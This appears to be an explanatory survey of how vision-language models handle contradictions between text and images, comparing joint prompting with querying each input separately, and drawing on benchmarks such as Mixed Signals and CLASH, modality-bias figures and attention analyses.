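# Detecting contradictions between text and images by querying a model on each input separately

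## Contradictory text and images, and the method in outline

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use them to read charts, interpret diagrams and answer questions about photographs, and the picture often comes with a caption, a report or a web page. The text and the picture usually agree, but when they support different answers, the model tends to follow one without mentioning the conflict.

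*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) gives the example of a hospital file in which a chest X-ray shows no sign of pneumonia but the report describes clear evidence of it. If a doctor asks a vision-language model whether the patient has pneumonia, the model can follow the text and answer yes, follow the image and answer no, or report that the two disagree. The doctor doesn't learn about the contradiction from a simple yes or no. A yes may lead to unnecessary treatment if the report is wrong, and a no leaves a sick patient untreated if the report is right and the X-ray belongs to someone else.

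Similar mismatches occur outside hospitals. Megagon Labs, in *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, mentions product pages with the wrong picture, teaching material with mismatched diagrams and news articles with misleading photographs. Faulty sensors, reporting errors and deliberate attacks can also cause mismatches, according to Hua, Yun and Pavlick in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025). ("Modality" means a type of input, here text or image.) Neither source gives frequencies. Opportunities for mismatches are probably growing, though, because, according to *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), vision-language models increasingly answer questions with the help of retrieved text, such as encyclopedia entries or the captions of similar photographs. Software picks this text, and perhaps no person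 has compared it with the image.

One remedy, called separate querying, is to ask the model the same question twice, once with only the text and once with only the image, and compare the answers. The usual practice, joint prompting, gives the model both inputs in one call. For the X-ray file, separate querying produces a text-only answer (yes) and an image-only answer (no). Since they differ, the system can output a mismatch label instead of an answer. The little direct evidence on how well this works comes mainly from *Mixed Signals*, by three researchers at Megagon Labs, and Lai and Huang's *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), from Academia Sinica in Taipei.

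### When a text and an image conflict

Pezeshkpour and colleagues start from a question Q, an image I and a text T, where the image and the text each support the same answer A. They then alter the text. The new version, T', supports a different answer A', while the image stays as it was. I and T form a matched pair, and I and T' form a conflicting pair:

- matched pair: I supports A, T supports A
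- conflicting pair: I supports A, T' supports A', and A ≠ A'

Here, an input "supports" the answer that a competent reader would draw from it, which may differ from the model's answer. Whether a text and an image conflict therefore depends on the inputs themselves, but separate querying compares only the model's two answers.

The alterations in *Mixed Signals* are small and mostly mechanical. One task is to decide whether two points in a network are connected. The image is a drawing of the network, and the text is its adjacency matrix, a table of which points have a direct link. The researchers edited a few entries by hand so that the matrix implied the opposite answer. For a task on polynomials, they chose the roots (the values at which the polynomial equals zero) at random between −10 and 10, plotted the curve, and replaced one root in the written formula. They rewrote the text of physics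 and chemistry problems so that it pointed to a different multiple-choice option, and removed any problem solvable from the question alone. In descriptions of photographs, they replaced a spatial relation with its opposite, such as "above" with "below". The remaining task is to decide whether a function is convex or concave, roughly whether its curve bends upward or downward. For this task, they multiplied every coefficient in the formula by minus one.

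That last alteration also shows that whether an image and a text conflict depends on the question. Suppose the image shows the curve of x² − 4 and the altered text reads −x² + 4. Someone who sees only the image would say the function is convex, while someone who reads only the text would say it isn't. But both would say the function equals zero at −2 and 2, because negating a function doesn't change its zeros.

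*Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels et al., 2025) also defines conflict in relation to a question. A text and image are in "task-relevant direct modality conflict" only if the text explicitly supports an answer that contradicts the image. A picture of a blue circle captioned "an image of a red circle" qualifies if the question is about colour, but not if it is about shape.

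*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict more broadly, as any inconsistency between the information in the two inputs, without reference to an answer. It divides conflicts into those over objects (a cat in the text but only a dog in the image), attributes (a red apple in one and a green apple in the other) and relationships (a cat on the table in one and on the floor in the other).

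The narrower definition fits separate querying better, because comparing two answers can reveal only differences that change an answer. If the report in the hospital file belongs to another patient whose lungs are also clear, both calls return "no pneumonia", and the system passes on that answer without detecting the misfiled report. The pair counts as matched for the question about pneumonia, so the method has worked as specified, though the hospital might have wanted it to catch the misfiling too.

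For a conflicting pair, Pezeshkpour and colleagues regard a report of the conflict as the ideal output. They count an answer of A as following the image and an answer of A' as following the text. A model's tendency towards one or the other is its modality bias, which they measure as

B = (percentage of answers that follow the image) − (percentage of answers that follow the text).

A hypothetical model that gives the answer matching the image on 60 of 100 conflicting pairs, the answer matching the text on 25 and some other answer on 15 has a B of +35. A value near zero doesn't show that the model notices conflicts, because a model that followed the image half the time and the text half the time would score zero even if it never warned of a conflict.

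"Something else" includes plain mistakes. Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) include an option for these in the multiple-choice questions of *CLASH*, a benchmark of photographs with altered captions. Each question has one option that matches the image, one that matches the caption, one that matches neither, and the correct choice, "Conflicting information – cannot answer". They wrote the questions so that either input yields an answer and the two answers differ, the same condition as in *Mixed Signals*.

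### Stored knowledge and false premises

Two other problems go by similar names in the literature and call for different responses.

One kind of conflict is between an image and what the model learned in training. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, call this a context-memory conflict, in which information in the model's input differs from information stored in its parameters. Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *KOALA*, created such conflicts by changing the colour or shape of an object in a photograph, such as a horse, and then asking about it. The correct answer is the new colour or shape. A mismatch label would not apply, because there is no second document to compare with the photograph.

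The two kinds of conflict can occur together. Lai and Huang pair each image of a strange scene with a sentence that supports the commonsense answer. A model that gives this answer may have taken it from the sentence or from its training. To distinguish these sources, they use separate notation for the answer the image supports, the answer common sense supports, and the external text. Withholding the text from a call removes the text's influence but, as Lai and Huang note of their own procedure, not the influence of training.

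The other related problem is questions with false premises. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking "What color is the ball?" about a photograph of a surfing dog with no ball in it. A good response points out that there is no ball. Carragher and colleagues produce similar cases by erasing an object, such as a bat from a child's hand, and asking what the child is holding. Researchers have also built benchmarks for this problem. *Judge Before Answer*, by Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), sorts false premises into three main types and thirteen subtypes. Under the grading instructions of *PVFH-Bench* (2026), an answer is correct if it rejects the premise or declines to answer because the object is missing.

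In the notation above, the image supports no answer A to a false-premise question because the question itself is at fault, whereas a conflicting pair gives two different answers. The boundary blurs when the premise comes from a separate text. If a caption describes a green ball beside the dog but the image shows no ball, a question about the ball's color gets the text-only answer "green" and the image-only answer "there is no ball". Designers have to decide in advance whether "there is no ball" counts as an answer, which determines whether the system should treat the pair as a mismatch.

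### Three ways to ask for a mismatch

*Mixed Signals* compares three strategies for getting a model to report conflicts. All of them work through prompts alone, without further training.

The "verbalized" strategy gives the model the question, text and image together, as in joint prompting, and adds an instruction to answer "Mismatch" if the text and image contradict each other.

The second strategy borrows from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is prompted to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The model again receives everything in one call, but the prompt gives it steps to follow in order: try to answer from the image alone, then from the text alone, then compare the results and either combine them or answer "Mismatch". If one input is not enough to answer the question, the model is instructed to extract any relevant information from it.

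The "decomposed" strategy is separate querying, with a model call to do the comparison:

1. Give the model the question and the image, without the text, and record the image-only answer.
2. Give the model the question and the text, without the image, and record the text-only answer.
3. In a third call, give the model a description of the task and the two recorded answers. Instruct it to combine them into a final answer, or to output "Mismatch" if they contradict each other.

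The wording of the prompts varies with the task. A combination rule turns the two answers into one output. This rule does not have to be a model call. For yes-or-no questions, a line of ordinary code could check whether the answers are identical.

The chain-of-thought and decomposed strategies both have the model examine the image, examine the text and compare the two, but they differ in what input the model has at each step. In the chain-of-thought strategy, the text about pneumonia is already in the input when the model interprets the X-ray. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore that text, but nothing enforces it. In the decomposed strategy, the call that interprets the X-ray never receives the report, so the report cannot affect the image-only answer.

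Querying each input separately loses information. The third call receives only the answers, so it cannot check the X-ray again if the image-only answer seems doubtful. It infers from a difference between the answers that the inputs differ, and this inference depends on the answers being accurate. If the model misreads one of the inputs, the method can raise a false alarm by labeling a matched pair a mismatch. It can also miss a conflict by giving an ordinary answer to a conflicting pair.

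### Detecting a conflict and resolving it

A system given contradictory inputs may be meant to detect the conflict, by reporting that the inputs disagree, or to resolve it, by deciding which answer to give. The strategies in *Mixed Signals* aim at detection. The model's task ends when it outputs "Mismatch", and someone else has to determine which input is right. Popordanoska and colleagues likewise want models to flag contradictions for human review.

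Joint prompting without any special instruction resolves every conflict by default, because the model still gives an answer. That answer alone does not show whether the model detected the conflict. A model that answers "red" to the blue circle with the red caption may have detected the contradiction and settled on the caption, or may have detected nothing. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about research on the inner workings of models. An experimenter who changes something inside a model and watches only its output cannot tell whether the change affected how the model detects conflicts or how it resolves them. Hua and colleagues similarly note that a model whose internal state carries information about whether an image and its caption are consistent does not necessarily use that information appropriately.

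Unlike detecting a contradiction, resolving it requires knowing how strong each piece of evidence is. *The Illusion of Grounding* states that a clear document should prevail when the model can hardly make out the image, but that a bare claim in a document is not enough to overturn a clear image. The paper's standard is an ideal observer who adds the log-likelihood ratios of the two inputs, assuming that their errors are independent given the true answer. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that yes and no are equally likely at the outset, that an X-ray favours no by 8 to 1 and that a report favours yes by 2 to 1. The combined odds are then 4 to 1 for no. If the X-ray is so blurred that it favours no by only 1.25 to 1, the combined odds become 1.6 to 1 for yes. The resolution changes, but the inputs contradict each other in both cases, so a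 system that only detects conflicts could give the same output each time.

A text and an image can contradict each other even when both are accurate. Popordanoska and colleagues mention a radiology report that refers to the wrong patient by mistake. The scan may correctly show one person's chest while the report correctly describes another's. The error is then in the filing, and a system that picks one input as correct will hide it.

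Lai and Huang's procedure resolves conflicts between text and images. The first call, the witness, receives the image and the question and writes a report of what the image shows. The second call, the arbiter, receives the question, the report and the external text, and gives the final answer. As in the decomposed strategy, the call that reads the image does not receive the external text. But no call processes that text separately, and the output is an answer instead of the mismatch label used in *Mixed Signals*. Lai and Huang score the answer against what the image shows, so a system that read images perfectly and ignored the external text would get full marks on their test without detecting any conflicts.

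## What goes wrong when a model reads both inputs together

Separate querying takes extra calls, so it is worth using only if joint prompting loses something that the separate calls keep. OpenAI's GPT-4o shows such a loss on the convexity task in *Mixed Signals*. It classified 92.5% of the functions correctly from the plot alone and 90.2% from the altered formula alone. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave it both, its answers favoured the formula by 65.2 percentage points, so at most 17.4% of them can have agreed with the plot.

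### How far models lean towards one input

That gap corresponds to a modality bias B of −65.2, since negative values favour the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured B for five models:

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.2 90B | Qwen2-VL 72B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph connectivity | +52.3 | +23.4 | −7.8 | +38.2 | +37.5 |
| Convexity | −65.2 | −53.5 | −53.9 | −39.8 | −7.8 |
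| Polynomial roots | +42.3 | +56.8 | −29.4 | −29.0 | −44.4 |
| Science questions | +19.1 | −42.4 | −46.4 | −44.4 | +6.0 |
| Photograph descriptions | +6.9 | −54.9 | −71.9 | −74.4 | −71.9 |

In this preprint, B ranges from −74.4 to +56.8. Only Llama leans towards the text on every task. The other four models lean towards the image on some tasks and the text on others. This complicates an earlier claim by Deng and colleagues that vision-language models have "blind faith in text".

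Which input a model favors also changes with difficulty. To exclude ordinary mistakes, the researchers analyzed a conflicting pair only if the model had answered the original matched pair correctly. On small graphs, models mostly followed the adjacency matrix, but on graphs with 32 or more edges, most relied entirely on the drawing. When finding roots, models used the formula for straight lines and shifted towards the plot from degree 2 upwards. In a few of the straight-line cases, a model listed both roots, which amounts to reporting the conflict. The pattern is less clear on other tasks. Models followed the text less on hard science questions, but many of their answers were simply wrong, and the Qwen models showed no steady trend on convexity.

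Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that models follow whichever input they find easier. They asked each model which input would be easier to use and compared its reply with the input it had followed. The two usually matched for the stronger models but less often for the weaker ones, whose explanations tended to discuss the task in general instead of the particular example.

Joint prompting can also make a model less accurate when the inputs agree. GPT-4o mini judged 96.6% of the spatial statements correctly from a description alone, but only 70.5% from the same description with a photograph that supported it. Its accuracy with the photograph alone was 35.9%, so the photograph apparently led it to misjudge statements it could judge correctly from the text. On convexity, however, the same model did better with both inputs (98.0%) than with the formula (95.3%) or the plot (91.4%) alone.

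### Conflicts between two texts, and between a text and an image

B measures which input a model follows, but a model might follow one input because it can't recognise contradictions at all. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this by presenting the same contradiction in different forms.

The researchers took 500 photographs, each with a question and answer, from the public dataset VQA-v2. For each photograph, GPT-4o wrote a description that supported a different answer. The photograph and this description made a text–image conflict. To make a text–text conflict, the researchers replaced the photograph with a description that agreed with it. To make an image–image conflict, they kept the photograph and used DALL-E 3, an image generator, to turn the contradictory description into an image. The question stayed the same in all three versions.

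The standard prompt asked the question without mentioning any conflict, and the model answered in its own words. GPT-4o then judged whether each response implied that the evidence was contradictory. The resulting rate measures how often models mention a contradiction unprompted.

Wu and colleagues tested three vision-language models (GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian), and all three were far better at recognising conflicts within one type of input than conflicts between text and image. The models recognised conflicts within one type about 90% of the time, but the rate fell as low as 3% for conflicts between the two. These figures probably come from different models, because a fall from 90% to 3% would exceed the 65% that the paper elsewhere gives as the largest deterioration.

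Poor image reading can't be the whole explanation, since the models caught conflicts between two images about as often as conflicts between two texts. The image–image test may have been somewhat easier, though, because a generated picture can differ from a photograph in many ways besides the one being tested.

Models also had trouble noticing conflicts across languages. The researchers generated conflicting news reports about invented events, such as two that put the gain from a new crop technique at 25% and 15%. Models noticed up to five times as many conflicts when both reports were in English, or both in Chinese, as when one was in each language. In a shopping task, GPT-4o missed a conflict between text and image when it told a user to buy an item labelled as a Hawaiian shirt although the picture showed an ordinary T-shirt.

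Prompting the model to report any conflict it found improved detection, as did asking it directly whether the pieces of evidence would give the same answer. Text–image conflicts remained harder to detect with both prompts.

#### The attention explanation

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of its input. The model splits its input into small units called tokens. At each step it gives every token j a score s_j and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

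weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

It then adds up the information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights.

Suppose a text token always scores 3 and an image token always scores 1. Two tokens of the same type then get half the weight each, but if a text token competes with an image token, the text token gets about 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the imbalance has no effect within one type of input. This would explain why a model can compare two pictures, or two passages, and still neglect a picture paired with a passage.

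To look for such an imbalance, the researchers split the output of attention into the parts contributed by text tokens and by image tokens, and measured the average size of each over all layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the text contributed more. They call this average a proxy, since some layers may have nothing to do with the answer.

They then changed the attention directly by adding a small constant to the scores of the image tokens. With the prompt that asked outright whether the answers would agree, this raised detection of text–image conflicts by 18 percentage points. The equivalent change for languages raised detection by up to 43 points. These interventions are better evidence than the measurements alone that unequal attention causes missed conflicts. However, the gain for images is small compared with the largest gap between conditions, so unequal attention may be only part of the problem.

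The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model on a mixture of text-only examples and image examples, but this barely helped, because each example still contained a single kind of task. They then combined a text instruction and an unrelated image instruction in one example and trained the model to answer both. On Qwen-2.5-VL, this reduced the attention imbalance by 34% and doubled the detection of text–image conflicts, although the training data contained no deliberate conflicts. Scores on other tests of visual reasoning also rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

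The most useful result for separate querying is that models detect contradictions between two texts at a high rate. Separate querying compares two written answers, so it probably replaces a text–image comparison, which models do badly, with a text–text comparison, which they do well. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, and their text–text condition used full descriptions instead of two short answers.

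### When "conflicting information" is one of the choices

Some stronger models can recognise contradictions in a joint prompt, at least when the prompt offers that answer. Popordanoska and colleagues gave models the photographs and altered captions from *CLASH*, along with its four multiple-choice options. GPT-5 chose the conflict option on 86.8% of the questions and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.5%.

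Smaller models from the same companies did much worse. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the conflict option 13.6% of the time and the image's answer 69.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the figures were 7.5% and 75.0%. Most of the open models also did poorly. LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose the conflict option on 0.2% of the questions and the image's answer on 75.4%. InternVL 1.5 chose the conflict option on 16.7% and favoured the caption.

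These figures probably overstate how often the models would mention a conflict unprompted, because the answer choices include "conflicting information", a hint that a user's question normally lacks. All 1,289 test questions also involve a contradiction, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a model that always chose the conflict option would score 100%. This makes the 63.9% scored by InstructBLIP, an older open model, hard to interpret.

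Even so, the results from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro weaken the case for querying each input separately, because two extra calls add less when a model can report most conflicts in one. This may not be true of every strong model, since Lai and Huang saw GPT-5.1's accuracy collapse when the accompanying text was false. Training can also narrow the gap for weaker models. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 0% to 77% after fine-tuning on *CLASH* examples.

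### The same questions with one input and with both

The most direct evidence for querying each input separately comes from asking a model the same questions with each input alone and then with both. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Modality Preference* with four open vision-language models, using only prompts. Their questions come from MC², a benchmark of images paired with conflicting text, and they also wrote matching text for each image. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the named input.

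| Model | Image alone: image's answer | Conflicting text alone: text's answer | Image and matching text: image's answer | Image and conflicting text: image's answer | Image and conflicting text: text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.40 | 87.85 | 94.50 | 47.25 | 42.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.35 | 87.30 | 94.45 | 32.70 | 55.25 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.80 | 87.05 | 95.85 | 33.45 | 54.55 |
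| InternVL3-8B | 82.50 | 85.80 | 93.95 | 30.10 | 56.75 |

Some of the drop when the inputs conflict is unavoidable, because a model that can read both inputs has two answers available and an ordinary reply has room for only one. The other answer is lost. It follows from the first two columns that each model read both inputs correctly on at least 68% to 74% of the pairs, depending on the model. On those pairs, separate querying would have produced two different answers for the combination rule to compare.

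Pan and colleagues also blurred the images in three stages. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from the image alone fell slowly, from 85.4% to 65.1%, but with conflicting text present, the share of its answers that followed the image fell from 47.25% to 3.2%. At the heaviest blur, the model could still read about two images in three, but its answers to joint prompts rarely reflected this.

The model could apparently still use that evidence when it read both inputs together. The researchers found 30 attention heads (small units that each calculate their own attention weights) that strongly influenced which input the model followed. Shifting these heads' attention towards the image raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that followed the image from 47.25% to 79.5%. This technique requires someone to decide in advance which input to favour, so it controls the answer without reporting the conflict.

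The table also gives a reason not to separate the inputs. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.5% of the time when the text matched the image, compared with 85.4% when it had the image alone. Pan and colleagues therefore object to just removing an input. Separate querying keeps both inputs, but the model can't use one to help it read the other.

*Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses when models judge whether a speaker in a video is positive or negative. In a typical conflict, someone says something pleasant in a sarcastic tone. Only one of the paper's two experiments uses ordinary prompted models.

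In that experiment, three vision-language models watched a muted video and then the same video with a transcript. Adding the transcript lowered accuracy by 46.1 to 53.1 percentage points. The size of this drop doesn't apply to videos in general, because the 620 clips were chosen for their misleading words. The researchers kept a clip only if most of a panel of four text-only language models got the speaker's sentiment wrong from the transcript, and human annotators then confirmed the mismatch. On 280 other clips, where the words gave the right answer, the prompted models scored between 89.6% and 99.3%.

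The other experiment uses a small language model that Wang and colleagues trained to combine text with features extracted from sound and video. Across four datasets, the model was right on 17% to 59% of the conflict cases with all inputs, and on 63% to 87% of the same cases without the text. The text in these cases suggested the wrong answer by definition, so removing it was likely to help. Each dataset also had only 20 to 73 conflict clips, and the model had learned from sentiment data in which words carry most of the useful information. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a general vision-language model treats a caption.

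To detect conflicts, Wang and colleagues ran the trained model on each input separately and compared the predictions. On one dataset, the video-only and text-only predictions disagreed on 73% of the conflict cases and on 27% of the cases where the inputs agreed. The latter would be false alarms in a system that reported every difference. The separate predictions still provided more usable information about the conflict than a measure based on the model's internal states, which did little better than chance on three of the four datasets.

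### What decides which input wins

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *When Modalities Conflict* that the input a model follows in a conflict depends on how sure it is of the answer it gives from each input alone. They count an image and a text as conflicting if the model answers the question differently when given only the image than when given only the text. This is the same comparison used in separate querying.

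They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible answer token. Entropy is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and higher when several answers share it. If H_t is the entropy of the text-only answer and H_v that of the image-only answer, the relative uncertainty is

ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v).

If the values were 0.4 for the text and 1.2 for the image, ΔH would be −1, meaning the model is more certain of the text.

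The researchers built simple coloured-shape problems to vary the difficulty of each input independently. They made images harder by shrinking or partly hiding the target, and made texts harder by giving the colour indirectly, for instance as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. All six open models in the study became steadily less likely to follow the text as ΔH rose. The researchers found the same pattern on tasks from MC².

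The models differed in their balance point, which is Zhang and colleagues' term for the point at which a model is equally likely to follow either input. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so they followed the text half the time only when it was clearly easier than the image. The LLaVA models were close to neutral or leaned towards the text. Near the balance point, a model's leading answer often switched back and forth between the image's answer and the text's from one internal layer to the next. The final answer alone does not show how close the decision was.

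This account fits some of the results in *Mixed Signals*. GPT-4o found polynomial roots correctly 98.8% of the time from the plot and 34.3% from the altered formula, and it favoured the plot when given both. But it slightly favoured photographs over their altered descriptions, even though it was 67.7% accurate with the photographs and 95.9% accurate with the descriptions. On convexity, it was about equally accurate with either input but strongly favoured the text. A single fixed balance point for GPT-4o would be hard to reconcile with all three results, although accuracy is only a rough substitute for entropy.

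Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, go further and call a model's preference between the two inputs essentially arbitrary. They tested 13 models on two question sets, giving each model one passage as text and another as an image. The two passages supported different answers, and both contradicted what the model had learned in training. The images were pictures of written passages, so the results may not apply to photographs.

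Their measure is 100 × (I − T) / (I + T), where I is the share of questions on which the model gave the image's answer in all three attempts, and T is the same share for the text's answer. A positive score means the model favoured the image. InternVL3-8B scored −93 on one question set when the image came first and +59 when the text came first. Reversing the order changed the sign of the score for 8 of the 13 models on that set and 6 on the other. The score can exaggerate small differences, because shares of 4% for the image and 1% for the text would give +60. Scores also varied between the question sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image strongly on one set but only mildly on the other.

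Comparisons by Pan and colleagues show similar instability with ordinary images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the image on 51.2% of the conflicting pairs in *CLASH*, but on 6.9% of those in a benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the 6.9% to 79.1%. The same kind of prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share on the Nguyen benchmark from 93.1% to 37.9%.

These findings undermine any argument for separate queries that assumes models are generally biased towards text. They also suggest that a fixed correction, such as always giving the image more weight, would be unreliable. But if the order of the inputs can change a joint answer, that is another reason for separate queries, since a call with only one input avoids the problem. A model that compares the two answers still receives them in some order (the prompt in *Mixed Signals* puts the text-only answer first), but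 the result of a simple check in code would not depend on that order.

Even with separate queries, a model's answer can depend on whether a passage is presented as text or as an image. Lee and colleagues also gave models a single passage that contradicted their training, either as text or as a picture of that text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage more often when it was a picture, with a score of +42.9 on one question set. A model like this could answer from the passage in the image-only call and from its training in the text-only call. The system would then report a mismatch between two copies of the same passage.

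## Asking about each input separately and comparing the answers

In the graph connectivity task, a model must determine whether a path joins two points, called the target nodes, in a network. To query each input separately, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used one prompt for the image, one for the text and a third to combine the answers.

### The three calls

In the image-only call, the model receives the drawing of the network, the names of the target nodes and the colour that marks them. It must determine whether the nodes are connected and give an explanation followed by "True" or "False". The prompt doesn't mention the adjacency matrix.

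The text-only call receives the matrix and the names of the target nodes, with the same question and answer format. Neither call depends on the other, so a system can run them in either order or at the same time. They have to be in separate conversations, because in a shared one the second call would also receive the first call's input and answer.

The call that combines the two answers receives neither the matrix nor the drawing. Its prompt labels each answer as coming from the text or the image but doesn't name the target nodes.

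The prompt has one slot for each answer but doesn't specify whether the slot holds the whole reply or only the final word. If the slots also hold the explanations, the model might find a gap in one explanation during the combining call and give the other answer instead of a warning.

A small example has four nodes, numbered 0 to 3. The drawing shows links between 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3, and the question is whether 0 and 3 are connected. In the matrix, a 1 marks a direct link between the row's node and the column's node. Each link appears twice, so removing the link between 1 and 2 changes two entries.

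```
Original matrix        Altered matrix

    0 1 2 3                0 1 2 3
0   0 1 0 0            0   0 1 0 0
1   1 0 1 0            1   1 0 0 0
2   0 1 0 1            2   0 0 0 1
3   0 0 1 0            3   0 0 1 0
```

1. The image-only call receives the drawing, which shows the path 0–1–2–3. The correct reply is "True".
2. The text-only call receives the altered matrix. Node 0 leads to node 1, which leads only back to node 0, so there is no way to reach node 3. The correct reply is "False".
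3. The combining call receives "True" and "False" and should output "Mismatch".

If the graph also had a link between 0 and 2, the path 0–2–3 would remain after the alteration, and both calls would correctly return "True".

Some of the original graphs had no path between the target nodes, so the researchers had to add one to the matrix. They avoided linking the two nodes directly. A direct link would make the task too easy, since the model could find the answer in a single entry without tracing a path.

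### When one input is not enough

Like the chain-of-thought prompt, both single-input prompts include an instruction to extract relevant details if an input is insufficient. This instruction matters when the necessary information is split between the two inputs. It has no effect on the graph task when the model can read its input, because the matrix and the drawing each contain enough information to answer the question.

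Suppose a text gives the mass of a block as 2 kg, a diagram shows it on a frictionless slope of 30 degrees, and the question asks for the force pulling it down the slope. The text-only call can return only the mass, and the image-only call only the angle. The combining call receives both values and has to calculate the force itself, as 2 × 9.8 × sin 30° = 9.8 newtons. This works because the calculation needs only two numbers from the inputs, which isn't true of every question that requires both.

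The graph prompts work against this instruction by requiring "True" or "False", with no option for "cannot tell". A model with too little information can put the details in its explanation, but it still has to guess the answer. If the system passes on only the final word, the combining call receives the guess without the details. Developers can avoid this by allowing "cannot tell" as an answer and passing on the whole reply.

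In their witness prompt, Lai and Huang instruct the model to report what the image shows, give a confidence score from 0 to 1, and mention any blur, darkness or obstruction and lower the score accordingly. This lets the model express uncertainty, but a report is harder to compare than an answer. For example, one image showed an ancient warrior with an electric guitar, while the false text described a shield and spear. The witness report mentioned the guitar, but also the spears, swords and shields that such a warrior would typically have. A comparison could find either a conflict or an agreement, depending on which part of the report it used.

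### One model or two

The Megagon combining prompt attributes the text-only answer to a language model and the image-only answer to a vision-language model. But the paper and Megagon Labs' summary both describe three runs of one vision-language model. This mismatch might affect how much weight the combining call gives to agreement between the two answers.

The text-only call can go to a separate language model, since it doesn't require image processing and some vision-language models perform badly without an image. Qwen2-VL 7B couldn't solve the tasks with the image missing, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues have no separate-querying results for it. A language model could have handled its text-only calls. But two models may differ in what they know and how they phrase things, so their answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the inputs.

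Using two models might also seem to make their errors independent, which would help because the system gives no warning when both calls make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

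The figure was 97% for Llama-3.2-90B-vision and the related language model Llama-3.1-70B. Pairing a vision-language model with the language model it was built from may therefore add almost no independence. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as possible causes.

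In both studies, however, every model answered the same text question. Separate querying gives the two calls different inputs, so a blurred photograph can cause a misreading only in the image-only call. Shared mistakes are more likely when both calls guess from what the models learned in training, so the correlations are more relevant to guesses than to misreadings.

### What the separate calls still share

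Withholding the text from the image-only call can matter a good deal, since including it lowered final accuracy for five of Lai and Huang's six models. But related information can still reach the call through the question, words in the image and the model's training.

Both calls receive the question, which may contain a claim from the text. If a doctor who has read the report asks "How far has the pneumonia spread?", the image-only call receives the report's diagnosis along with the X-ray. Asking "Does the patient have pneumonia?" avoids this. Popordanoska and colleagues faced a similar risk in *CLASH*, because they generated the questions from altered captions. Their quality checks tested whether every candidate answer, including the one from the image, fitted the question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) compares questions generated from the image alone with those generated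 from the image and accompanying text.

The wording of a question can also lead the model to answer from common sense instead of the image. One of Lai and Huang's example questions is which utensil people typically use to eat soup from a bowl. The picture shows a fork, so the reference answer is "fork", but "spoon" is a reasonable answer to the question as written, even for a model that recognises the fork. This may partly explain why accuracy on these unusual images was low even without accompanying text, ranging from 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56.3% for Gemini 2.5.

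The image-only call also receives any words in the picture, such as chart labels, text on product packaging or a name stamped on an X-ray. In one control condition, *Which Source Wins?* (2026) replaces each chart with a picture of a plain table, so answering from the image mostly requires reading. If the same incorrect caption appears in the text and on the image, both calls receive the error and may give the same wrong answer. Masking the words in the image would prevent this, but a chart is often useless without its labels.

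The model's expectations also affect both calls. Vo et al. (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, asked models to count features such as the stripes in an Adidas-like logo. Removing the backgrounds nearly doubled counting accuracy, raising it by 21.09 percentage points, which suggests that familiar surroundings had prompted models to give the expected number. Suppose such a logo has four stripes but the text describes three. If the image-only call returns "three" because the Adidas logo normally has three stripes, its answer matches the text and the system misses the conflict.

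Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that a scene can also lead a model to report an object that isn't there. They replaced an object in each photograph with an unrelated one and asked models whether the original object was present. Depending on the model, the answer was still yes in 27% to 63% of cases.

*The Illusion of Grounding* recommends reversing a conflict to test whether a model's answer comes from an input or from a bias toward a concept. In the logo example, the reversed pair would have three stripes in the image and four in the text. A model that answers "three" to both versions is probably biased toward that number, wherever it appears. Developers could check the image-only call similarly by running it on each logo.

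### Comparing the two answers

Even if both answers correctly describe their inputs, the comparison can treat two ways of saying the same thing as a conflict, or miss a contradiction between similar phrases.

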